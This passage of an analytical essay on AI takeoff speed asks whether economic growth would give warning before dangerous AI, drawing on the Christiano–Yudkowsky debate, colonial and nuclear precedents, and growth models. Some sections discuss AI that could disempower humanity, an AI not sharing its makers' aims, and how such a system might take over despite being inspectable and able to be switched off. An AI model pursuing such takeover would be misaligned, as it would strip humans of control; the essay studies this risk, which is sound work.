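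Migration is a poor comparison for factories, however. Admitting more migrants changes a country's own population, while a country that refuses to build robots may lose its export markets to a neighbour that does. Shulman and Yudkowsky discuss the American economy in more detail, and Shulman, using figures from 2021, finds large areas where regulation does little to stop automation.

| Part of the US economy | Approximate size | Why AI could spread there |
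|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | The law permits robotic factories, and firms can choose friendly locations |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | AI could help with sales and management |
| Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels | $1 trillion | AI could take orders and track stock |
| Software | Nearly $500 billion | Regulators hardly touch how firms write it |
| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | The main limit is how well robots work |
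| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Regulators have been keen to allow cars about as safe as human drivers |

Even in medicine and law, Shulman adds, a licensed professional could carry out the machine's advice and serve many more people.

Software made up about 2 per cent of American output at the time, so if AI had written all of it for nothing, there would have been a one-time direct saving of about 2 per cent. For a larger gain, people would have to buy much more software, or the new software would have to make other industries more productive. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Amazon, which could not ship ten times as many goods just because its warehouse costs fell to a tenth. Shulman replies that Amazon's sales have grown faster than its logistics costs have fallen, and that it still has plenty of market share to win. He thinks that large numbers of very charismatic chatbots, working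 in sales and coaching manual workers, would be enough to more than double GDP, even after allowing for the Baumol effect, in which the activities that technology fails to improve take up a growing share of spending.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded by a list of opportunities. He says the same reasoning in early 2020 would have led people to expect some country to let firms sell the new Covid vaccines before American approval, at a high price if necessary. Shulman answers that pharmaceuticals are in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, and that governments still approved and distributed those vaccines faster than ever before. He argues that past growth figures already reflect a normal amount of foolish regulation, so he would reduce his forecast for AI by the usual proportion and still expect a very large effect.

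Shulman is more convincing on whether AI could raise growth at all. Yudkowsky's claim that growth will stay ordinary requires barriers to automation in nearly every large industry and nearly every country, and such barriers are hard to imagine for factories and software. But Christiano's view requires several years of very fast growth, and firms that are allowed to automate may still do so slowly.

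Regulation could also delay growth more than it delays a dangerous AI system. Software is one of the least regulated industries on Shulman's list, and companies can use AI to write better AI without anyone's permission, while clinics and building sites may have to wait for approval. Shulman partly agrees. As AI becomes more capable, he expects AI researchers' wages to rise so high that much of the effort goes into further AI research, but he also thinks the weaknesses that stop AI from fully automating research will hold it back in other industries.

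Christiano agrees that barriers to AI research would have the opposite effect. He thinks a very sudden takeoff is likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. AI's unused abilities would have built up in the meantime.

None of this requires AI to improve in jumps. In a discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI*, which makes a similar case about regulation, one participant points out that such barriers are a reason to expect a slow takeoff without economic consequences, not a discontinuous one. The regulatory argument is therefore compatible with continuous AI progress, but it makes economic growth a less reliable indicator of that progress.

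### An odd prototype beside the main industry

Christiano assumes that companies will spend so much on AI that they find most of the good ideas early. Yudkowsky thinks they could spend a trillion dollars and still miss the important one. He suggests that the dangerous system might be a strange prototype developed outside the main industry, and that its makers might spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He cites the Wright brothers' aeroplane as a precedent, because other firms' spending on trains, ships and cars did not produce a slightly worse aeroplane first.

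Christiano replies that a new invention usually has to get much better before it matters much. The first aeroplane, for example, had almost no practical use. As engineers improve an invention, more people see its value and invest in it, and its progress starts to resemble that of an ordinary industry. He names nuclear weapons as the most extreme case he finds plausible for AI, and says that even they were less abrupt than what Yudkowsky expects (Christiano and colleagues).

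The two also disagree about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading human player of the board game Go in 2016. Yudkowsky treats it as a break from the earlier trend that happened despite other companies' spending on software. Christiano estimates that its successor AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of that trend. But hardly anybody had been spending money on Go programs before DeepMind replaced lone programmers with a well-funded team. Christiano expects such jumps to become much rarer once an industry is spending heavily.

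His explanation is reasonable, but it depends on where we draw the boundary of the industry. Go programs were a neglected corner of software, which was a crowded field overall. If the idea that matters for dangerous AI is in a similar corner, investment in the whole field offers little protection. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year, because companies would then have had little time to find the easy improvements.

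Christiano's most general answer is that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the world-ending prototype, whatever that is, but more slowly. If the prototype can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, a system from years earlier could have done so in a month, so the earlier system would have taken off first.

This makes a one-day takeover less likely, but a month is still far too short for growth to serve as a warning. To get to a boom, we have to repeat the reasoning. Before the system that needed a month, there was one that needed a year, and before that, one that improved AI only about as fast as human researchers do. Christiano accepts this chain, and expects AI to overtake human researchers at about the time it matches their speed. Each step relies on the impact premise, since the slower system must be able to do the same kind of thing as the faster one. Yudkowsky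 denies this when he compares AI to a nuclear pile, which does not produce a slower explosion when it is below the threshold.

### Ordinary growth until the end

Christiano's essay describes a fast takeoff as one in which growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent, without a period of 30 per cent growth in between. Yudkowsky says this misdescribes his view, because he expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent until everyone dies in a matter of seconds, leaving no human economy to measure.

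Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its trend because it is one of the smoothest measures we have. It is the sum of a huge number of small things, and most products pass through several stages of production, so a great improvement at one stage leaves the others as bottlenecks. An AI system that could build self-replicating machines would not need the existing economy, so these bottlenecks would not slow it down. This is a direct objection to using growth to gauge AI progress, since output would respond least to the kind of AI he fears most.

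His scenario also shows a weakness in the four-year test. If the AI goes on to transform the solar system within days, we can count that as output doubling within a year, which makes the takeoff fast. But if we count only what people produce, output never doubles within four years or one year, so the test gives no result.

Christiano expects world output to depart from its smooth trend gradually. As in the two-part economy described earlier, growth would turn upwards once AI contributed about as much as people do. He guesses that AI's impact would then take about a year to double, rather than a few weeks. That is slower than the yearly tripling that barely counted as slow in the earlier example, so growth would have more time to rise, unless something cut the process short.

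Christiano offered to bet that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that this was possible under his model, though he agreed that it would fit Christiano's much better. Christiano complained that a view is very hard to test if it predicts strange events at the end but nothing unusual before then. That is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's confidence, but it doesn't make ordinary growth in the early years any more reassuring, because both views predict it.

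Shulman takes a position between the two. He expects broadly human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion, or the end of the world, in less than a year. But he expects "tons of economic value" before that, because AI systems with weaker general intelligence would have other advantages, such as far more experience than any person could acquire. Christiano is himself uncertain and, according to Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

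### Continuity and AI progress since 2021

In 2021, Christiano predicted that developers would release bad coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and that these would greatly speed up programming before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. Programming is a useful test of Christiano's view because his prediction was more specific than Yudkowsky's.

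Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems can now often complete very large software projects if the results are easy to check. It also describes the trend in AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that AI completes half the time. The time horizon doubled roughly every three and a half months in 2025 and then rose sharply at the start of 2026, although the 2026 measurement was unreliable.

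AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity, or break from the trend, by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. If time horizons double every three and a half months, a model with four times the expected horizon is only seven months ahead of schedule, so even a startling new model may be a small discontinuity. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that large discontinuities, which are extremely rare in other technologies, would be more likely in AI, but it regards the question as open.

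Shulman told Yudkowsky that he would change his mind if progress in automated programming or university-level competition mathematics suddenly sped up because of a single discovery much more important than the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Several models in a row that beat expectations, as Redwood Research describes, are weaker evidence than that. They suggest that the trend is faster than people thought, and they fit the continuity premise better than they fit a threshold like that of a nuclear pile, though they don't rule out a later threshold.

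80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* likewise describes AI as becoming a little more useful every month for years, while opinion about it swung wildly. After a period of scepticism in 2025, many experts suddenly began to predict in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

One can also accept that AI improves continuously but reject Christiano's claim that slightly weaker AI would soon transform the economy. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no single level of AI capability has special significance, and that comparisons with nuclear weapons lead to bad predictions. This is close to Christiano's continuity premise, but the paper also argues that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world, and that even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain.

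The speed of recent progress also makes his four-year test harder to pass. If time horizons kept doubling every three and a half months, they would grow more than tenfold each year and more than 13,000-fold over four years. The test would be passed only if firms made a great deal of money from the AI available near the start of that period, while their suppliers were already selling something far more capable.

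## Historical cases of power and technology running ahead of growth

In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo treats the European conquest of the Americas as a precedent for AI, because a group with better technology gained lasting power over others while world output was still growing at close to its old pace. He notes that by 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and that their ships and coastal forts dominated the oceans. The industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760, and on the graph he uses, growth in world output speeds up only around 1850.

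Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return came some time before 1700. In 1000, nobody could have known whether Europeans, East Asians or neither would dominate the world, but by 1700 the answer was fairly clear and other peoples could do little about it. He recalls that Christiano once described slow takeoff as the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150-year gap from 1700 to 1850 would last between 18 months and 15 years.

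The point of no return came at different times for different societies. The Aztecs had lost by 1521, but 1700 looks early for China and India. Emperors in Beijing and Delhi still ruled most of the two countries then, and together they produced nearly half of world output, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano replied that growth was already "pretty crazy" by 1700. He found from Maddison Project data that Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700. Even the first rate was very fast by earlier standards. It doubles a population every 500 years, so from 5000 BC to AD 1000 it would have produced about 4,000-fold growth, whereas rough estimates of actual growth are nearer 50-fold.

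Kokotajlo replied with a data series for world output in which growth had fluctuated for centuries. He imagined an observer who could have dismissed the growth before 1700 as noise, or as recovery from disasters such as the Black Death. Christiano pointed out that the years from 1000 to 1500 include the disasters as well as the recovery, and that growth over the whole period was still unusually fast. Kokotajlo accepted that his observer now looked "pretty silly" and that the case was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between the point of no return and faster growth. He still considered such a gap plausible for AI.

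Christiano's figures were for population and Kokotajlo's were for output, so they were partly comparing different things. The two grow at similar rates in farming societies, where incomes stay near subsistence and a larger economy mostly means more people, but the difference matters for this dispute. The output rates below follow from estimates that Maddison published in 2007, and the population rates are Christiano's.

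| Yearly growth | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |
| World output | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.52% |
| British population | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| British output | 0.25% | 0.67% | 1.02% |
| Spanish output | 0.18% | 0.26% | 0.42% |

Newer research has not replaced the early world figures. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* still takes its pre-1820 growth rates from Maddison's last database, released in 2010. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2024) updates the national series for income per head but keeps, with two changes, Maddison's 1990 benchmark for comparing countries.

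These figures support Kokotajlo on world output. Growth rose only from 0.15 to 0.20 per cent a year after 1500, and it fell from 0.29 per cent in the sixteenth century to 0.11 per cent in the seventeenth. Someone who had Maddison's figures in 1700 would have seen growth slowing. Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) dates the acceleration of the world economy to after 1820, though it finds earlier pockets of growth. World output did grow faster between 1700 and 1820, but China, which had no industrial revolution in those years, accounts for almost half of the increase.

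Christiano is right about Britain, where output growth more than doubled after 1500. Income per head rose more slowly. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts its growth at 0.13 per cent a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48 per cent from 1700 to 1870. An earlier set of estimates, *British economic growth*, finds that growth before 1700 came in bursts, the strongest during the Black Death and in the late seventeenth century. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, allow for the effect of plagues on wages and conclude that English productivity did not grow before 1600, then rose by about 2 per cent a decade. That turning point came after Spain had conquered Mexico and Peru but well before Britain ruled India, so growth in the leading country could have been a warning sign for India but came too late for Mexico and Peru.

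National growth would also have been a poor guide to which country was about to take over. Spain conquered far more than Britain did in the sixteenth century, but its output grew by 0.45 per cent a year, compared with Britain's 0.76 per cent. Spanish growth almost stopped in the seventeenth century, yet Spain kept its empire. The Netherlands fits Christiano's view better, because its output grew by 0.86 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700 while it built a trading empire in Asia. But some of that growth resulted from Dutch power overseas, so that part could not have been used to predict it.

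A conquest can be hard to see in world output even if the data are good. Maddison estimates that Latin American output fell by almost half between 1500 and 1600, as war and epidemics killed much of the population. The loss equalled about 1.4 per cent of world output in 1500 and was spread over a century in which world output rose by a third.

All these numbers are rough. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* notes that the Maddison Project covers only 11 European countries for 1750 and five for the 1300s. The economists Elio Lo Cascio and Paolo Malanima have revised Maddison's totals for Europe, and their figures would support Kokotajlo's argument. They show European output growing by just 0.18 per cent a year from 1500 to 1700, then by 0.51 per cent a year from 1700 to 1750.

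Christiano also rescaled the episode to the present. In his version, American output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven. Kokotajlo's observer recognises a new era only at the end of the second doubling, after several years of strange events. Christiano said that this would not surprise him, so the two may disagree less than it first appeared. But a modern observer should notice sooner. A seven-year doubling requires growth of about 10 per cent a year, which is above Kokotajlo's 9 per cent mark from the beginning. Governments also now publish output figures every year, whereas nobody had such figures in 1700.

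### Past doublings of world output

AI Impacts, with Kokotajlo as corresponding author, searched the record for periods that fail the general form of Christiano's test and found two. The clearer one is the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, which took 1,000 years, while every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000. For the other, the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, AI Impacts had to extrapolate. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by a third of the amount needed to double, so at that pace the previous doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, well over the test's limit of 24,000.

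In another near miss, world output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. The period passes only because output doubled within an earlier 1,200-year stretch, ending in 1200. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so much of the later rise was recovery. The result is fragile because it depends on where the period starts, and in May 2020 AI Impacts marked the spreadsheet behind the search as "temporarily wrong".

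The industrial revolution easily meets Christiano's standard for a slow takeoff. By Maddison's figures, world output doubled between 1600 and 1820, then doubled again in about 60 years. But European states had conquered most of the Americas before the first of these doublings was complete. A takeoff can therefore count as slow even if conquest comes before growth, and the same could happen with AI at a much higher speed.

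### Steam engines, dynamos and computers

General-purpose technologies provide evidence about how late growth can arrive, whereas colonial conquest bears on how early power can shift. Economists use the term for inventions such as steam power that keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and prompt further inventions. Matthew Barnett brought this literature into the debate when he raised costly restructuring in his comment on Kokotajlo's essay.

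The economic historian Paul David made the electric dynamo the standard example. Factories first used electric motors in about 1884, but according to Devine (1983), steam engines still supplied around 80 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery at the turn of the century. Electric motors supplied 78 per cent of it in 1929. David and Wright (2003) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929.

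Manufacturers had good reasons to wait, because their existing plants still worked and replacing them would have lost money. Many firms added motors to the old equipment in a system called group drive, in which each motor turned a shaft that drove several machines by belts. The large gains came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could occupy a single storey in a lighter building, with its machines arranged in the order that materials passed through them. Workers could alter one department without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and many firms built one only when investment boomed in the 1920s.

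Some of the delay had little to do with engineering. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because town governments no longer controlled the utilities. The end of mass immigration from Europe also pushed real industrial wages 50 to 70 per cent above their level a decade earlier, so firms hired more carefully and kept workers longer. David and Wright think the surge needed both cheap electric power and the new labour market. With different politics, the 35 years between the first electric factory and the surge could have been ten years shorter, or longer, so we can't assume the same delay for AI.

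The surge was also small compared with what growth criteria require. Productivity rose by 76 per cent in manufacturing over the decade but by only 22 per cent in the private economy as a whole, or about 2 per cent a year. Electricity mattered, but it never produced 9 per cent growth. The dynamo is thus evidence that an important technology may never produce a growth explosion, and weaker evidence about how long an explosion would take if one were coming.

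Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year between 1929 and 1966, but by 0.04 per cent a year between 1966 and 1989. Output per hour did not begin to grow faster until around 1997. David considers three explanations: the statistics were wrong, people had oversold computers, or the change was real but slow. He favours the third, because firms needed new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and rules, and these usually take decades to develop.

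Steam is a less clear case. James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769, and Bouscasse and colleagues find that English productivity growth stayed at about 2 per cent a decade until 1800, then rose to 5 per cent between 1810 and 1860. They attribute much of the faster output growth to the declining importance of land, not to productivity. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) cite "Engels' Pause", about half a century of British industrial innovation in which wages stagnated, as another example of a long wait. But wages can stagnate while output rises, and Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth.

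AI might shorten the delay between a new technology and the growth it brings. A firm can run new software on computers it already owns, and a capable enough system could help plan the kind of reorganisation that took factory owners a generation to work out. But if growth requires robots and new plants, the owners of old plants will again have reason to keep using them until they wear out.

### Investment that the accounts miss

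Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the statistics exaggerate such delays. When firms adopt a general-purpose technology, they spend heavily on retraining staff, redesigning work and developing new products. These investments are valuable, but national accounts largely leave them out, which distorts measured productivity.

Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and their employer moves ten of them to redesigning the business around AI. Output falls to 90 with the same workforce, and statisticians record a 10 per cent fall in productivity because they don't count the new methods the ten workers are developing. A few years later, those methods let all 100 workers produce 120 units. Statisticians record a rise of a third from the low point and credit all of it to productivity, although part of it is the return on an investment they never counted. Measured productivity first falls below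 true productivity and later rises above it, which gives the "productivity J-curve" its name.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the missing investment. If a firm buys a dollar's worth of computers and its market value rises by several dollars, investors are probably valuing the training and reorganisation that went with them. In the version published in 2021, they calculate that counting the investment that accompanies computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017.

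That is a large error by economists' standards, but it could not hide explosive growth. Even if the whole gap had built up within ten years, it would have amounted to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. AI could require much more unmeasured investment than computers did, but on this evidence the J-curve only modestly supports the idea that output might already be soaring while the statistics look ordinary. It fits better with a real delay, in which firms give up output today to produce more later.

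### The atomic bomb

The dynamo did not enable anyone to take over the world while manufacturers were rebuilding their factories. Nuclear weapons are a closer match for Kokotajlo's argument, because they changed the balance of power but had little direct effect on growth. In August 1945 the United States was the only state that could destroy a city with one bomb, yet its output was about to fall because the country was demobilising. David recalls that the atomic age began with threats of incineration and promises of power "too cheap to meter". The threat was real immediately, but cheap power never arrived on anything like the promised scale.

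So a government that judged nuclear physics by its contribution to GDP would have badly underestimated its importance. But only a country that had already industrialised could have built the bomb so quickly. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and built enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium. The economic growth that made the bomb possible had started more than a century earlier, which is closer to Christiano's picture of wealth and military power rising together.

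The Manhattan Project was easy to miss in the national accounts because it cost only roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of American output between 1942 and 1945. A rival looking for signs of the bomb would have done better to track uranium, physicists and construction sites. AI projects may be similarly hard to spot in economic data, since a training run that is huge for one company can be small relative to the world economy.

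The atomic bomb gave the United States a sudden gain in destructive power, but this did not automatically lead to control of the world. The American monopoly lasted only four years, and the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. It is hard to say whether the monopoly was a decisive strategic advantage that the government declined to use, or was never large enough to be one.

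### From conquerors to machines

The colonial case shows that power can shift before growth accelerates. Kokotajlo claimed little more than this. He wrote that a point of no return before faster growth would not be "totally inconsistent" with history, and he warned against relying heavily on such analogies.

To estimate a probability from these cases, we would need to know how often power shifted before growth accelerated and how often it shifted after, and nobody has counted. Kokotajlo chose European colonialism because it fits the pattern, but a fair sample would also include failed conquests and inventions that made countries richer without changing who ruled them. AI Impacts searched systematically for doublings of output, but not for shifts in power. It is also unclear whether the colonial conquests should count as one case or dozens, because they took place in different regions over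 several centuries, with changing motives and technologies.

Kokotajlo also wonders what in colonial history would correspond to an AI system that does not share its makers' aims. He suggests companies growing stronger than governments, new technology corrupting Western values, or the American Revolution. The American Revolution is the most interesting of these because Britain had founded the colonies that broke away. But the rebels were human, wanted many of the same things as their former rulers, and kept trading with them.

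Cortés came to Mexico from outside and had soldiers and local allies, and the Aztecs had no control over how he had been raised or equipped. An AI system would start inside the institutions of the people it might displace, on computers they own. They could inspect it, restrict it and switch it off, at least at first, which should make a takeover harder than conquest was. But the AI would not have to cross an ocean or win a battle to reach decision-makers, because they would already be asking it for advice. The colonial record does not show which of these differences matters more.

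## What growth models say about when output would move

No past technology could do most human work, so history is a poor guide to how quickly output would respond to one that could. We can instead use a growth model to work out the response from stated assumptions. The simplest model is the two-part economy described earlier, in which people produce a fixed 1 unit a year and AI produces a small amount that multiplies by *g* every year.

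### Human output plus AI output

Let *a* be AI output at the start of the first year in which total output doubles. Then:

> 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), so *a* = 1/(*g* − 2)

If AI output triples every year, the first year in which total output doubles begins when AI produces as much as people do. If AI output grows tenfold every year, that year begins when AI produces an eighth as much as people do. If AI output only doubles every year, total output gets closer to doubling within a year but never does.

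| Growth in total output | AI output triples yearly | AI output grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the doubling year | 2% | 0% |
| Three years before | 7% | 0.1% |
| Two years before | 20% | 1% |
| One year before | 50% | 11% |
| The doubling year | 100% | 100% |

In the first case, output grows by 98 per cent over the four earlier years, so even a little growth in human output would make this a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. In the second, it grows by less than 13 per cent. An extra 1 per cent of growth could easily be mistaken for an ordinary good year, so there would be roughly one year's warning in the statistics. If AI output grew 30-fold every year, growth would be only 3.4 per cent in the year before output doubled.

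A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, the post that introduced this model, also puts the dividing line at roughly a yearly tripling. The reply is evidently by Christiano, since the commenter mentions having proposed the four-year test. He thought the output of general AI systems was already more than tripling each year. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, though almost all of that probability was in scenarios close to the line.

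Christiano suggests watching how much these systems earn before AI becomes transformative. If they earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thinks a slow takeoff is very likely. If they earn only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff is slow depends on how we value speculative investment in AI. The simple model shows why revenue matters. If people produce $100 trillion a year, AI output four years before the doubling year begins is about $1.2 trillion with yearly tripling, but only $1.25 billion with yearly tenfold growth, which is too small to spot in figures for world output.

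### Complements and bottlenecks

Adding the two outputs treats people and AI as perfect substitutes. Christiano expects them to be complements to some extent, so together they produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. We can illustrate this by adding a joint term, 2√*a*, to the total. If AI output grows tenfold every year, growth in the four years before the doubling year is now 1, 3, 10 and 32 per cent, so the acceleration is visible in the statistics about two years before the doubling year instead of one. If AI output triples every year, total output roughly quadruples over those four years, which is clearly a slow takeoff.

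The joint term is invented and rather generous, but Christiano thinks that even modest complementarity would slow takeoff significantly. For instance, AI might handle short tasks while people handle long ones, and he gives perhaps a 30 per cent chance that this division alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow. One commenter thinks complementarity is low enough to ignore. That could be right if firms gain most by removing people from a process altogether, since a person who checks every step limits the whole process to human speed.

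Christiano also lists reasons why *g* might change. Progress in AI depends on computers and experiments, which grow more slowly than the supply of AI researchers, and investment cannot keep rising at its recent pace. On the other hand, most AI systems might work on AI research, whereas few people do. If half of all AI output went back into AI research, progress would speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. AI output would then start to grow faster just before it became large enough to notice, which would leave less warning.

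Complementarity raises growth early on but holds it down later, when the tasks AI cannot do become bottlenecks. Real output growth is the average of each product's growth, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose half of spending goes on products whose output doubles every year, and half on products whose output grows by 2 per cent. Total output grows by 51 per cent. But the first group gets cheaper, and people may not want unlimited amounts of it. If its share of spending falls to 2 per cent, total growth falls to about 4 per cent, even though its output still doubles every year. Erdil and Besiroglu cite work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which this effect limits growth even when automation is nearly complete.

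Tom Davidson has estimated how much such bottlenecks would limit output. If AI took over half of all tasks, people could move to the other half. That would double the number of workers on each remaining task, so output would double as long as AI kept pace. AI could do far more of its own tasks, but the extra work would add less and less unless people also did more of theirs. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI could raise output eightfold at most.

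If AI automates a fraction *x* of tasks, his formula implies that output rises to between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³ times its old level. Automating a fifth of tasks would therefore multiply output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating three-quarters would multiply it by between 4 and 64. How visible these increases are depends on how long they take. A doubling over five years means growth of 15 per cent a year, while a doubling over twenty years means 3.5 per cent, which would hardly stand out.

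### From capability to output

Davidson's full model, which Open Philanthropy published, estimates the time between AI that "could readily" automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. It weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and it counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that depends on the brain. AI could readily automate a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to use the AI and could do so within a year by making it a priority.

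The model treats computing power as the main input to AI progress. It multiplies the physical computation used to train a system by the quality of the software to get "effective compute". Davidson's best guess is that automating all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating a fifth of them, though he thinks anything from 10 times to 100 million times is plausible. If only human effort and investment drove progress, crossing that gap would take about eight years. With AI also speeding up research and the economy, his best-guess inputs give about five years. Across 10,000 runs with varied inputs, the median was about three years, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

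In a second set of runs, Davidson assumed that fully capable AI needs much less training, and the median fell to 1.7 years. The steep rise in AI time horizons since 2025 makes that assumption look more plausible. The transition in the model is continuous but quick. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where progress is gradual but also fast and terrifying.

The model also gives the pace of world output at various times before AI could do every cognitive task. These are medians from the first set of runs:

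| Years before AI could do all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of world output | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 170% |

On these figures, growth reaches Kokotajlo's 9 per cent mark about five years before full automation becomes possible, as Christiano would expect. But the model has no deployment lag, so output rises as soon as AI can raise it, and Davidson warns that this makes the growth rates too high. As a rough correction, we can shift the output figures later. A three-year lag would put 9 per cent growth about two years before full automation becomes possible, and a five-year lag would put it at about the same time.

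Davidson thinks that by that point there would very likely be AI able to disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. In setting out the best case for a fast takeoff, he adds that such AI would probably exist somewhat earlier. He also considers the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI being able to kill everyone. Because of deployment lags, he expects this gap to be many years shorter than in his model and "plausibly negative". So although growth rises first in his model, he accepts that the order could be reversed in the real world.

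The lag would probably also vary between industries. Davidson expects it to be short in AI research and chip production, which face fewer regulations and don't have to win over wary customers. A shortage of equipment could widen the gap between AI progress and output. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers, using only today's machines and buildings, would raise output about sixfold but speed up research on computer hardware about a hundredfold.

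The research organisation Epoch AI used similar reasoning in its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE. The model centres on what Epoch AI calls an automation feedback loop, in which investment pays for computation, more computation lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. In *GATE* (2025), the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual 3 per cent a year while automation is under way.

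In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) find that economic growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks, and that it passes 30 per cent when AI has automated between 50 and 70 per cent. They then made the model more cautious by assuming that AI firms cannot capture all the value of their research, that investors doubt how far automation can go, and that workers who lose a task to AI do not move to another. Growth was still 12 per cent a year when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks. If their model is roughly right, growth could accelerate before AI can do every task.

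The dates are much less believable. With its standard settings, GATE has the world economy growing by 23 per cent in 2027, about seven times the OECD's forecast. Potlogea and Ho call this growth extremely unlikely. The model also has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025. These figures are so high partly because the model leaves out the slow spread of technology between firms and lets AI replace manual workers without the robots this would require in practice. Epoch AI recommends reading the results as a description of how the parts interact, without relying on the exact numbers.

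In the GATE model, investment rises long before output does. Spending on computing can exceed 10 per cent of world output while AI still produces little, because investors expect enormous returns later. Much of this money is diverted from other kinds of investment, so total output can look normal while its composition changes a great deal. A government could therefore learn more from what firms are building than from total growth.

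GATE is less useful for the scenarios that worry Kokotajlo. In the model, a single benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise a typical household's consumption over time. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that this leaves out competition between AI firms and any decision to hold back new capabilities, the latter being one of Kokotajlo's routes. Potlogea and Ho add that a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself rapidly without more hardware, cannot happen in GATE unless the whole economy grows by roughly 1,000 per cent a year. The model's assumptions therefore rule out a world in which AI research accelerates dramatically while economic growth stays at ordinary rates.

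### Automated research and automated production

The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) distinguishes automating production from automating research. If machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines, growth rises dramatically even without new inventions. Suppose a robot produces enough in a year to pay for two more robots, and its owners reinvest a fifth of what it produces. The number of robots then grows by 40 per cent a year, and output soon grows at nearly the same rate. Natural resources could slow this growth, but Trammell and Korinek calculate that if payments for natural resources made up 5 per cent of income, automation would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold.

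Automating research alone has a less certain effect on growth. Growth may accelerate if many AI researchers can work usefully at the same time, but it may not if some steps must happen in sequence or depend on slow experiments. An AI company that automated its own research while people still ran the factories and hospitals would fit Kokotajlo's research-tools route.

Trammell and Korinek also describe a model in which growth looks normal until it accelerates. Firms already know how to build a robot that can do any job, but workers are cheaper, so nobody builds one. Wages rise with ordinary growth until the robot becomes the cheaper option. Firms then start building robots, and growth keeps accelerating. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come eventually "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent". As with Kokotajlo's expensive AI system, the capability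 can exist for years without showing up in output.

Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion about AI that can broadly replace human labour, for three reasons. First, research gives increasing returns. Any number of workers can use the same idea, so doubling both the workforce and the stock of ideas more than doubles output. Growth has slowed partly because human populations no longer rise with output, but an AI workforce could rise with it.

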